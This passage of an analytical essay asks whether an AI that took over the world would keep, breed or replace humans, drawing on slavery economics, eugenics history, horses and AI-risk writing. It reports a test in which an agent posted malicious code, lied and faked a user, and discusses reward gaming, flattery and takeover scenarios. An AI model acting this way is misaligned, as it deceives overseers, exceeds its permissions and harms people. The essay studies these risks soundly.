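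Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that people could stay useful to a superintelligence. They respond to the comparison with horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence could get more use out of people's matter and energy by rearranging them into something more efficient. They say better technology would keep giving it more options, as the car did for people who had relied on horses. They claim more generally in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

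This argument is persuasive about the long run. The human body evolved to survive and reproduce, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the best possible device for mining ore or repairing servers. But the argument concerns what a superintelligence could eventually build, not how long that would take. An AI with a perfect robot design would still need someone or something to make the first robots, so people could remain necessary for years even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the end state.

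### What comparative advantage leaves open

Thompson answers the claim that machines would be more efficient. In a footnote, he concedes that the AI may be better than people at producing zinc, but argues that its attention would be worth more elsewhere, for instance on interstellar engineering. It would therefore gain by leaving the zinc to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to show that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

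Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes them itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries save time by trading, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

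Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes the workers exist. Nobody in the example has to decide whether feeding the Sylvanians is the best use of Sylvania's land.

Suppose a person's work is worth 5 units a year to an AI in control, and its machines could produce 50 units with the land and energy that keep that person alive. The AI would have to decide whether to keep using the land and energy for that person or give them to the machines.

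| The AI's decision | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give work to someone who will live anyway | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Keep someone alive for the sake of the work | 5 | 50 | −45 |
| Have another child born for the sake of the work | 0 for years, then 5 | Up to 50 | A loss throughout |

Comparative advantage explains why the AI might give work to people who will be alive anyway, perhaps because it can't take their land or keeps them for some other reason. It does not give the AI a reason to add anyone. Thompson's point about the AI's valuable attention doesn't provide a reason either, because the AI could leave the zinc works to simple machines and cheap software.

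The result would be different if people used resources more efficiently than machines. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But people have to get those 100 watts from food. If crops turn 1 percent of the sunlight on a field into food, one person needs a field that receives 10,000 watts. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20 percent would produce 2,000 watts of electricity from the same field. The AI would have to compare what a machine can do with 2,000 watts to what a person can do with 100. By this measure, machines have long been better at arithmetic, but people are still better at jobs such as fixing the plumbing in an old house.

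Even if an AI wanted people's work, they might be no safer from coercion. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two countries in Ricardo's example can refuse to trade, so neither accepts a deal that leaves it worse off. A dictator who had conquered both could still use comparative advantage to decide who should make what, but the workers might gain nothing from it. Similarly, a superintelligence could force people to work instead of paying them.

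*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic, arguing that people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes, so people could specialize and become more productive as the number of AI workers grows. But it also assumes that people will control the wealth that AI creates, which they would not if an AI had taken over. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, but doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

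### Longer than a childhood

The AI would also have to predict its labor needs decades ahead, since breeding people for work would be useful only if it still needed them once they grew up. A child born in December 2026 will turn eighteen in December 2044, and training for skilled work can take several more years.

The dependence has to last well into adult life, because the worker must first pay back the cost of being raised. If slavery had ended when the boy in the economist Mourier's example was thirty, his owner would still have lost money on him.

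Uncertainty about how long an AI will need human workers has the same effect as a high interest rate. Suppose the AI is perfectly patient, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that machines will make human workers unnecessary. The chance that it will still need them in twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. It should therefore value a newborn's future work roughly as an owner would at 11 percent interest. In Mourier's example, a newborn was a liability at any rate much above 7 percent. If the yearly chance were only 2 percent, the AI would have a 67 percent chance of still needing workers in twenty years, and births might be profitable.

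Machines take far less time to add than human workers. An AI that wants another programmer or manager can copy software onto a new computer in minutes. Robots take longer because they have to be built, but a factory can make thousands in a few weeks. The Chinese company PrimeBOT announced its 5,000th personal robot on October 25, 2026, and its 10,000th two weeks later (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*).

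Most robots that do serious physical work today are still specialized machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, most often for transport and logistics.

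Humanoid robots, which could in principle take over jobs designed for human bodies, are much rarer. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year, reported in 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026), show that only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing. More than 60 percent were used for entertainment, research, education and data collection, and another 19 percent guided visitors or helped shoppers. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids in the headlines.

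An AI that seized control today would still need human workers. People maintain the power grid, run the mines, build the data centers and work in the factories that make robots.

But a child born now would compete with the robots of the 2040s. Shipments of humanoids in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times as high as a year earlier. If they kept quadrupling every year, which is unlikely, manufacturers would ship more humanoids in 2032 than the roughly 130 million babies born worldwide each year. *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (Gunn, 2026) reports a much slower forecast, in which American production reaches 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035, when a child born today would be eight or nine.

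Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla has started early production of its Optimus robot on a line designed to make 1 million a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", though his companies have often missed such targets. If each robot could work 140 hours a week at a human pace, which no company has yet shown, one year's production would do as much work as 3.5 million people working 40 hours a week. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and they will take about two decades to reach working age.

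All these forecasts assume that people remain in charge and that AI is not yet superintelligent. An AI that controlled the world's factories could switch far more of them to making robots, and might design better robots. But a violent takeover could destroy the supply chains that robot factories depend on. Human labor would then stay valuable for longer, though it would also be harder to feed children too young to work.

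### Eight billion people to start with

Even an AI that expected to need human workers for a long time might not need more of them. The world has more than 8 billion people, most of working age. An AI that had just taken over would want some of them in mines, power stations and factories, but it would not need the many who now sell insurance, write advertisements or work in shops. Retraining an adult takes months or a few years, which is much quicker than raising a new worker.

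Labor would thus be plentiful from the start, and an AI that already controlled the whole world would have nowhere to sell the surplus, unlike Virginia slaveholders, who sold theirs elsewhere. It would therefore have little interest in births.

The AI could also keep its workforce going for a generation or two without forcing anyone to have children. It could leave couples alone, which Engerman thought might have been the best policy for slaveholders. This might eventually stop working, because birth rates have been falling in most countries and are already too low in many of them to keep the population from shrinking. An AI that expected to still need billions of human workers in 2150, more than a century from now, would have a reason to become pronatalist.

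### Backup caretakers

An AI could value human labor highly and still want few people. The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody described such a case in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse might disable an AI and all its robots at once but leave people unharmed, and people are good at improvising repairs. The AI might therefore keep a small population as caretakers, in addition to its own backup systems.

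A few people would give the AI most of this protection. Suppose it keeps ten separate groups, and each has an even chance of restarting the machines after a disaster. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. Ten more groups would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, but every additional person would use resources and make the population harder to watch. Nobody expects the AI to keep the number to a minimum for both reasons.

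The caretakers would also have to be content, because their work would begin when the AI was disabled and could not make them do it. A planter could send an overseer into the field, but these workers would have to want the AI back. In A. Nobody's view, the AI would give them comfort and security and make itself their only source of both. Thompson's idea that people could bargain by withholding their work would apply especially strongly here, unless the AI had raised them never to think of it.

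The AI would still need some births. If 10,000 caretakers lived to eighty on average, about 125 babies a year would keep their number steady, and the AI would want to prevent any more than that. A. Nobody considers several ways to do this, including drugs or genetic changes that weaken the wish for children, artificial wombs, lotteries, and permission to have a child as a reward for loyal service. The essay treats reproduction as the weakest point of the plan, because people might come to resent an AI that forbade them to have children.

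If the AI let only loyal people have children, it might change the population without intending to. Temperament is partly heritable, so each generation might be somewhat more docile than the last. This would be unconscious selection in Darwin's sense. An AI that chose parents to get docile children would be breeding for traits, even though it wanted those children for their work.

Too much docility could make people less useful to the AI. A commenter on the essay asked whether people an AI had made fully obedient could still think flexibly in an emergency. A. Nobody shares the concern and suspects conditioning people through their surroundings would be safer than altering their genes. The commenter also doubted the AI would choose people at all when it could build sealed backup machines. A. Nobody, who expects AI to wipe out humanity, calls the essay "a little weak" and presents the scenario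 as a thought experiment.

### How an AI's position differs from a planter's

A planter could do little about his need for labor. Inventors patented a cotton-picking machine in the United States in 1850, but machines did not pick most of the crop until about 1960. A slaveholder who raised an enslaved child in 1850 could be confident that people would still pick cotton by hand in 1870. A superintelligence could itself work on replacements for human workers, so it would have some control over how long it needed people. The more it valued human work, the more it would gain by finding a substitute that took fewer resources.

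Planters could also sell a child long before the child could work. A single AI would have no buyers, so it would have to wait until the child could work. Several rival AIs might trade in people, which could give babies a price again. In Thompson's version with rivals, people are free to move, and the AIs compete for them by taking less from them. An AI that could prevent people from leaving would not need to compete.

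A patient AI could want births more than any planter did, because it might value a child's future work as much as work done now. If it were certain that it would need human workers for centuries, and that no machine could make better use of the resources they consumed, it might raise children whom a planter in debt would have considered a bad investment.

Slaveholders wanted work from the people they held, but also sex, status and the satisfaction of being obeyed. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that an AI need not want to dominate, because natural selection gave people that desire and has not shaped AI. Developers select for friendly systems, much as breeders selected for friendly dogs. The article mentions a reply from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks competition between AI companies is itself a form of natural selection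 and will make AI selfish.

An AI without these desires would have less reason than a planter to whip or rape anyone, but it might also be quicker to get rid of people who could no longer work. Several slave states required owners by law to support enslaved people in old age, but humans could not enforce such a law against an AI that had taken control.

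## If the AI valued particular human properties

An AI with no use for human labor might still value something about people, such as their approval, happiness or curiosity. Galton drew up his own list of good qualities and tried to persuade others to accept it. An AI would get its list, if it had one, from its training, and its developers might not learn what it contained until the AI had the power to act on it.

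### How training could produce such a value

Developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it produce answers, score the answers, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped invent at OpenAI, the scores are based on people's judgments. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will like, and the AI is then trained until its answers score well with that model.

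Christiano now thinks this is dangerous. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the method rewards an AI for getting a high score, which is different from helping anyone, and that AIs are learning to game the grading. Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He compared the odds to a coin flip if developers keep going as fast as they can (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

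His main example in Toronto came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to help complete its task. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied about what it had done and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. This is good evidence that an AI can pursue a goal at people's expense, but since the agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle, it is no evidence that the AI valued anything about people.

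Other AIs have been too accommodating. Andon Labs, which has AI models run vending machines, found that the models gave up profit to keep customers happy. One offered $50 in future credit for $1, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. abramdemski worries in *abramdemski's shortform* that companies will keep using such ratings too crudely and react only when the harm causes a public backlash.

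An AI that flatters people may have learned only a habit, but training could also give it any of several goals that would have earned the same scores. One AI might want high ratings, another might want to see people express delight, and a third might want people to get what they would choose for themselves. All three would give pleasant, helpful answers as long as people were rating them and could retrain them. They would act differently once they could get what they wanted in other ways. The AI that wanted ratings could seize the computer that records them, and would then no longer need people.

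Some people hope that an AI trained on human writing will come to care about kindness and friendship as humans understand them. *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that such training makes human ideas more prominent in an AI's thinking. But it denies that an AI that has learned the words for these values will pursue what we mean by them.

### An AI that wanted delighted users

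In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company that trains an AI called Mink to delight its users so that they will keep paying a monthly fee. Mink becomes far more capable than the AIs of 2025, develops preferences of its own and gains the power to satisfy them.

In the simplest version, Mink wants exactly what its training rewarded, which is conversations in which a user expresses delight. It looks for the cheapest supply, as factory farmers do with meat, so it would want to keep people on drugs, or have them "bred and domesticated for delightfulness" and kept in cheap cages for life. Mink would be breeding for traits, and the people in the cages would not need to do any work for it.

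Later versions of the Mink story make the link between its training and its preferences less direct. Mink might prefer synthetic conversation partners because they never get sad, much as people came to enjoy sex with birth control even though evolution shaped them to have children. Or it might like odd patterns in the numbers that represent words inside a language model, so that its favorite conversation is gibberish. It might even come to like angry talk because it had trained heavily on conversations that ended with users buying a $500 monthly plan. Mink keeps living people only in the simplest version, which is described as a fairytale.

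They also say that none of these stories is a prediction. They claim that the relation between what developers train for and what an AI ends up wanting will be complicated. In the critical review *More Was Possible*, Collier objects that the book is full of examples that don't quite make sense. One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that developers can watch what an AI does and retrain it, which evolution could not do. The authors reply that nobody would bother to correct a preference while it was still harmless, and that its worst consequences would appear only once the AI could reshape the world. This is a good reason to expect developers to miss some bad preferences, but it doesn't show that they would miss nearly all of them.

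If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI that bred people for a property would be an unlikely accident. Its training would have to work well enough to make it care about human beings instead of some substitute, but badly enough that it cared about the wrong thing about them.

### Four goals with different consequences

People's fate would depend less on which property the AI valued than on the role people had in its goal. Delight can again serve as the example.

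An AI might value delight in anything that can feel it. People would then be just one way to produce delight, and probably not the best. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the book's website, makes this argument about an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but a superintelligence could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. It applies the same argument to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things, and to the AI company xAI's hope that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will want humans around. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that other minds would almost certainly be more interesting to study.

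A commenter on *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether, if an AI kept contented people who no longer grew or thought for themselves, a simulation of happy beings wouldn't do as well or better. An AI that valued happiness and agreed might breed people only until it could build the simulation. Similarly, farmers still breed cattle while several companies try to make beef without cows.

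Another AI might count only human beings, not robots or simulations, and want the human population to be as delighted as possible on average. It would prevent births that were likely to lower the average, and would choose parents, edit embryos or clone the best person it could find. But it would have no reason to want many people. It would prefer one person who scored 91 for delight to a billion who averaged 90. Galton never faced this problem because he took a populous nation for granted.

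If the AI wanted as many delighted people as possible, it would breed for both numbers and traits, as the broiler industry already does with chickens. It would do this even with no work for people to do, because every additional delighted person would be a gain. The AI would also have a strong reason to reduce the resources each person needed. If it set aside 1,000 gigawatts for them, it could support 10 billion bodies that use 100 watts each, or 20 billion that use 50. It might therefore breed people to be small even if it cared nothing about size. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such people to live in something like a farm, since housing that used fewer resources would allow the AI to keep more of them.

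Finally, an AI might value people as they are, along with their own choices. It would let them decide whether to have children and with whom, even if they had so few that the population shrank with every generation. In that case, an AI that valued the survival of humanity would at some point try to raise the birth rate. An AI that left the choice to people could still change the number of births without meaning to, for example by making everyone rich or by giving lonely people an artificial companion they liked better than any human.

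| What the AI values | A child likely to lack the property | One more child likely to have it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delight in anything | Prevents the birth | Prefers a better substitute | Replacement of people |
| A high average among humans | Prevents the birth | Wants the child only if it raises the average | Breeding or editing for traits, perhaps with very few people |
| The number of delighted humans | Prevents the birth or alters the child | Wants the child | Breeding for numbers and traits |
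| People as they are, with their own choices | Leaves it to the parents | Leaves it to the parents | Neither |

Making an AI respect people's choices is harder than it sounds. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI cares a little about "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or let their values change but steer them toward its own tastes. They also think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably change them in some ways, as a person who loves nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children.

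In *Ant aligned humans*, the philosopher and computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines people who serve ants. He distinguishes people who look after ants according to a human idea of what is good for them from people who do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts. The second group can also fail the ants. In one of his stories, a disease spreads because the humans never tried to learn enough about the world to stop it. An AI that respected human choices about children would have to decide whether to act on the choices people make now or on those they would make if they understood as much as it did. If it relied on its own guess about the latter, it could end up controlling people's choices while trying to respect them.

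### Breeding people as people bred dogs

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a superintelligence might domesticate humans as humans domesticated wolves. The AI might select for docile people, who would be easier to predict and less likely to rebel. It might also breed specialists, some with a gift for mathematics and others for spotting patterns or keeping the peace, as some dog breeds have keener sight or smell. It might favor calm people, who would feel less stress and fear, or bodies that used less energy, resisted disease or lasted longer.

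According to the post, the program might begin by gently encouraging people with the desired traits to have children together. It would then introduce genetic changes under the pretext of preventing disease, until ordinary reproduction disappeared.

Specialist castes would make sense only if the AI needed human minds for its tasks. But an AI that could manage the breeding of a species over centuries would surely be better at mathematics than anyone it bred. The other three traits would make more sense if the AI kept people for another reason. For example, an AI that wanted as many delighted humans as possible would benefit if they were small, healthy and rarely sad.

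The value to an AI of breeding people for docility depends on when it could do so. While the AI was still weak enough to be threatened by a rebellion, it would not have the generations that breeding takes. By the time it could decide who had children everywhere on Earth, a rebellion would hardly threaten it. Docile people might still need fewer guards, but that is a modest benefit for a program lasting centuries.

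An experiment with foxes suggests how quickly selective breeding can change a trait. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. In each generation his team typically let only about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males reproduce. After ten generations, 18 percent of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which sought out human contact, and after twenty, 35 percent did. Foxes can breed at a year old. If a human generation takes twenty-five years, ten generations would take 250 years and twenty would take 500. The foxes also had a head start, because their ancestors had lived on fur farms for decades.

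An AI would have quicker ways than breeding to make people docile. One commenter on the post points out that it could condition them psychologically, and Mink's drugs would work on living adults. An AI that talked to billions of people every day might get most of what it wanted by persuading them, without controlling their reproduction.

### What embryo selection and gene editing can do

According to the post, a superintelligence would skip slow breeding and change genes directly. Some tools for this already exist in limited form.

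Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilization (IVF). Doctors collect eggs, fertilize them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for five or six days. They take a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. For a condition caused by one gene, such as Huntington's disease, they can pick an embryo without the faulty version. For traits that depend on thousands of genetic variants, a computer adds up the variants' small known effects into a polygenic score. Several American companies sell these scores to couples, mostly to compare embryos' risks of disease, and some also offer predictions of height or intelligence.

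The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is roughly

G = i × r × σ / √2

Here r is the correlation between the score and the trait, σ is the trait's standard deviation in the population, and i is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws exceeds the mean. The value of i is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less genetically than unrelated people do.

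The best scores for height explain about 40 percent of its variation among people of European ancestry, so r is about 0.63. Scores for personality explain much less. In the table, r is 0.1 for docility, on the assumption that a score would explain 1 percent of its variation.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain in height | Gain in docility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 cm | 0.08 standard deviations |
| 10 | 4.8 cm | 0.11 standard deviations |
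| 100 | 7.9 cm | 0.18 standard deviations |

Real gains would be somewhat smaller, because the scores are less accurate when comparing siblings and much less accurate for people whose ancestors came from other parts of the world. Even so, choosing among ten embryos would raise average height about as much as stopping the shorter half of the population from having children, which would add 4.5 centimeters at a heritability of 0.8. An AI could use embryo selection to change the next generation's traits without forbidding anyone to become a parent. But if it wanted docile people, scores like today's would barely help.

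The number of embryos is another limit. A round of IVF usually gives a couple only a few embryos, and collecting the eggs is hard on the woman. Growing eggs or sperm from ordinary cells such as skin cells, called in vitro gametogenesis, could remove this limit. Researchers have bred mice this way. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells and fertilized some of them, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes and the team stopped the experiment after about six days.

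If the technique worked reliably in humans, a laboratory could also turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, make more embryos from these and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. At six months per round, ten rounds would take five years, compared with 250 years for ten ordinary generations.

Gene editing changes DNA instead of choosing among the versions that parents pass on. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of genetic material to guide a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. Newer versions can replace a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for his own rare mutation. Both treatments were meant to change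 cells in the patient's body without changing the DNA the patient would pass on to children.

Edits to an embryo could pass to every later generation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His edits did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy, and may not have reached all of the girls' cells. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

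A safe and accurate edit would be enough for a trait that depends on one gene, but most of the traits a breeder of people might want are more complicated. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 variants to height, nearly all with tiny effects. Nobody knows which changes would make a child reliably docile, or what else those changes would do, so editing could fail even if the tool made every change accurately.

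### Why slow selection would be unnecessary

Ordinary breeding has the great advantage of requiring almost no knowledge of biology. Farmers improved cattle for centuries without knowing what a gene was. A controller that could decide who had children but understood little biology would have to use the same method.

A superintelligence that controlled hospitals and laboratories could compare the DNA, health and behavior of billions of people. It would probably soon learn far more about which genetic variants matter than researchers can learn from the volunteers they study today. It could then make many edits at once, including combinations of variants that no parent has.

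An AI that edited human genomes might still have to wait to see the results. It could test an edit to a liver enzyme in a dish, but it could observe temperament only in a living person. If it could not predict how a brain would develop from an altered genome, it would have to raise some children and watch them. This would take years, perhaps two decades, whereas selection over many generations would take centuries.

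An AI with this much skill would also have alternatives to altering children. If it valued delight in any kind of being, it could build minds that experience delight, or appear to, and stop keeping people. If it valued delighted humans in particular, it could alter the brains of living adults. Slow selection would therefore appeal mainly to an AI that controlled human reproduction before it had mastered biology, and the time between the two might be short.

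One odd exception is that an AI might value people only if they were conceived in the ordinary way, as some dog breeders care about an animal's pedigree as well as its looks. It wouldn't value people who had been edited or cloned, so it would have to choose parents and wait for their children to grow up, much as a eugenicist would have done.

### Whether contented people could complain

The LessWrong post questions whether any of this would be bad, since selected people might suffer much less than people do now. It calls the objection that they would have lost their autonomy emotionally appealing but hard to defend logically, and notes that dogs are generally happier than captive wolves. But a captive wolf is a poor comparison for a free person, and the program would clearly harm people alive when it began, who would lose the choice of whether to have children and with whom. The happiness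 of later generations would not reduce that loss, just as it would not have reduced Carrie Buck's.

Their descendants would have a less obvious complaint. If the AI chose their parents, or picked each of them from ten embryos, any other choice would have produced different people. A docile woman born this way could not say that the AI had made her worse off, because without its program she would never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It applies less clearly to editing. If an AI altered an embryo that would have become a person anyway, that person could compare her life with the one she might have had without the edit. So the quick method could leave descendants with a stronger complaint than the slow one.

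Their contentment would also be weak evidence that the AI treated them well. The AI would have selected them to be content under whatever conditions it provided, so they would report about the same satisfaction in a cheap cage as in a comfortable house.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the AI's power itself, however the AI uses it. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers that had taken control might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes.

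Slavery shows why this is plausible. Some owners in Louisiana let couples marry and never separated them, but those couples were not free, because their owner could have sold either spouse the next morning. Likewise, a superintelligence that let people have as many children as they liked would still dominate them if it could stop them whenever it chose. Sparrow's objection therefore applies even to an AI that values people's own choices. He thinks a guarantee that the AI will never harm anyone is not enough if it would still be able to when it wanted. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Christiano comes close to this view. Wells quotes him as saying that a takeover would more or less end human self-determination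 even if nobody died.

The best reply to Sparrow is that hardly anyone has ever been free by this standard. He thinks citizens of a republic can be free because they can overthrow a government that ignores them. But an army, or a large enough majority, could crush any single citizen, and no greater power exists to stop it. The citizen is protected because soldiers and neighbors reliably don't want to do this, and laws and habits help keep it that way. If reliable motives can make people free among their neighbors, such motives should count for something under an AI too. Freedom would then depend on how reliable the AI's motives were and whether people had good grounds to trust them.

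Sparrow could answer that the members of a majority would have to act together, and any of them might refuse, while a single AI needs nobody's cooperation. This difference means that people would need much better grounds for trusting an AI than for trusting their neighbors, but it doesn't show that no grounds could be good enough.

A right to leave might help. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, contrasts dogs, whose owners provide everything, with cats, which can ignore people and go out for the night. He would like people to keep a similar ability to refuse AI and walk away from it. People can largely do this with today's products, but a superintelligence that controlled the world could stop them.

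The reply to Sparrow is much weaker when an AI has altered people to be content. On Pettit's account, power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest what it does, which requires their own judgment. Unaltered people under a kind AI could notice bad treatment and object to it, and an AI that valued their choices would have a reason to change how it treated them. If the AI had bred them never to object, it could make a serious mistake about what was good for them and nobody would tell it.

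## If the AI valued neither

An AI that had no use for people's work and didn't value any of their traits would have no reason to breed them. It might still let them live and have children. Horses are the best-documented case of a population that lost its usefulness to those who controlled it.

### Horses after the tractor

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the fall in the horse population at more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910. American statistics support this figure, although the date of the peak depends on whether mules are counted. *Time* reported 23,015,902 horses in the country in 1910 and 21,472,772 in 1920, but farmers were still adding mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) gives a combined total of almost 26 million for 1920, close to the all-time high, and fewer than 3.4 million for 1958. According to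 USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, the 1959 farm census counted fewer than 3 million, about 88 percent below the 1920 total.

Over the same decades, the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. By 1954, tractors outnumbered horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

The early part of this decline could have happened without owners killing any horses. Between 1920 and 1940 numbers fell by 44 percent, or about 2.9 percent a year. If a work horse lives for twenty years, about 5 percent of them die each year, so the population shrinks at that pace when owners replace only two of every five that die. In the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture advised farmers to breed more mares, apparently because it feared a shortage once the existing animals grew old. But farmers had little reason to raise foals if they expected to buy a tractor soon.

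After 1950 the decline in horses and mules reached about 10 percent a year, too fast to be explained by old age alone. Slaughterhouses killed 185,000 of the animals in 1956, equal to nearly half of that year's decline, and most of the meat became dog and cat food. In 1940 slaughter had equaled only 6 percent of the decline.

Many of the remaining work animals belonged to farmers in the South with small plots of cotton or tobacco, who could not afford a tractor for so few acres. Two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. About 15 percent of all horses and mules on farms did no farm work, and people kept some of those only for riding.

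According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, horse numbers reached their lowest point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, and by 2002 farms had 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys. Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* says that Americans now keep horses both for practical purposes and for pleasure. A population can therefore survive losing its main use if enough owners enjoy keeping the animals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but think people would have kept even fewer horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate.

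Horses are an imperfect guide to what would happen to people. Most horses have foals only when an owner arranges it, so births fell once owners lost interest. People have children without an owner's help, so a controller who wanted fewer births would have to intervene.

### "Surplus" people in North Carolina

Officials in North Carolina did intervene, and economists have asked whether those officials targeted people whose work nobody wanted. Unusually, the state's sterilization law let local welfare officials petition to have their own clients sterilized. Between July 1958 and June 1968, surgeons sterilized 2,163 people with the approval of the state's Eugenics Board. About five in six lived outside institutions. Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, accounted for 267.

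In *The Economics of Race and Eugenic Sterilization in North Carolina* (2010), Price and Darity found that counties where Black people made up a larger share of the population had more sterilizations, but found no such link for any other racial group. In 2020, they and the economist Rhonda Sharpe used the same records to test whether sterilizations also rose with the surplus population, their term for people whom officials might have considered unproductive and expensive to support.

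They had no direct count of such people, so they used each county's poverty rate to predict how many members of a racial group would live there, and called the difference between the actual and predicted numbers that group's surplus. They then compared surpluses and sterilizations across all 100 counties. Sterilizations rose significantly with the Black surplus in five of the six versions of their main analysis, and in four of six when they added more controls. The white surplus was significant in two of the main versions and in none with the added controls, and the Native American surplus was significant only for some of the sterilizations in institutions. The economists concluded that the state was trying to reduce the number of Black people it considered unfit and unproductive, and they called this genocide.

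The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it sounds. A county's surplus doesn't measure how many people there were out of work. It is the error in a statistical prediction, and in the median county the Black surplus was about −2,300, which can't be a number of unwanted people. The measure also tends to be larger in counties with more Black residents, so it may partly repeat the finding of 2010. Two of the added controls, the numbers of people in state psychiatric hospitals and in centers for the intellectually disabled, date from 1980, twelve years after the last sterilization in the data. The study also finds a correlation across counties, which doesn't show why an official chose a particular woman.

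Mechanical pickers were taking over the cotton harvest in these years, which fits the idea that machines had made some people's work unnecessary. But the study has no data on who lost work to them. It is safer to say that North Carolina practiced negative eugenics, that welfare costs were one of its motives, and that the burden fell heavily on Black residents. A century earlier, a slaveholder there would have counted many of the births the state prevented as gains.

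### The argument from indifference

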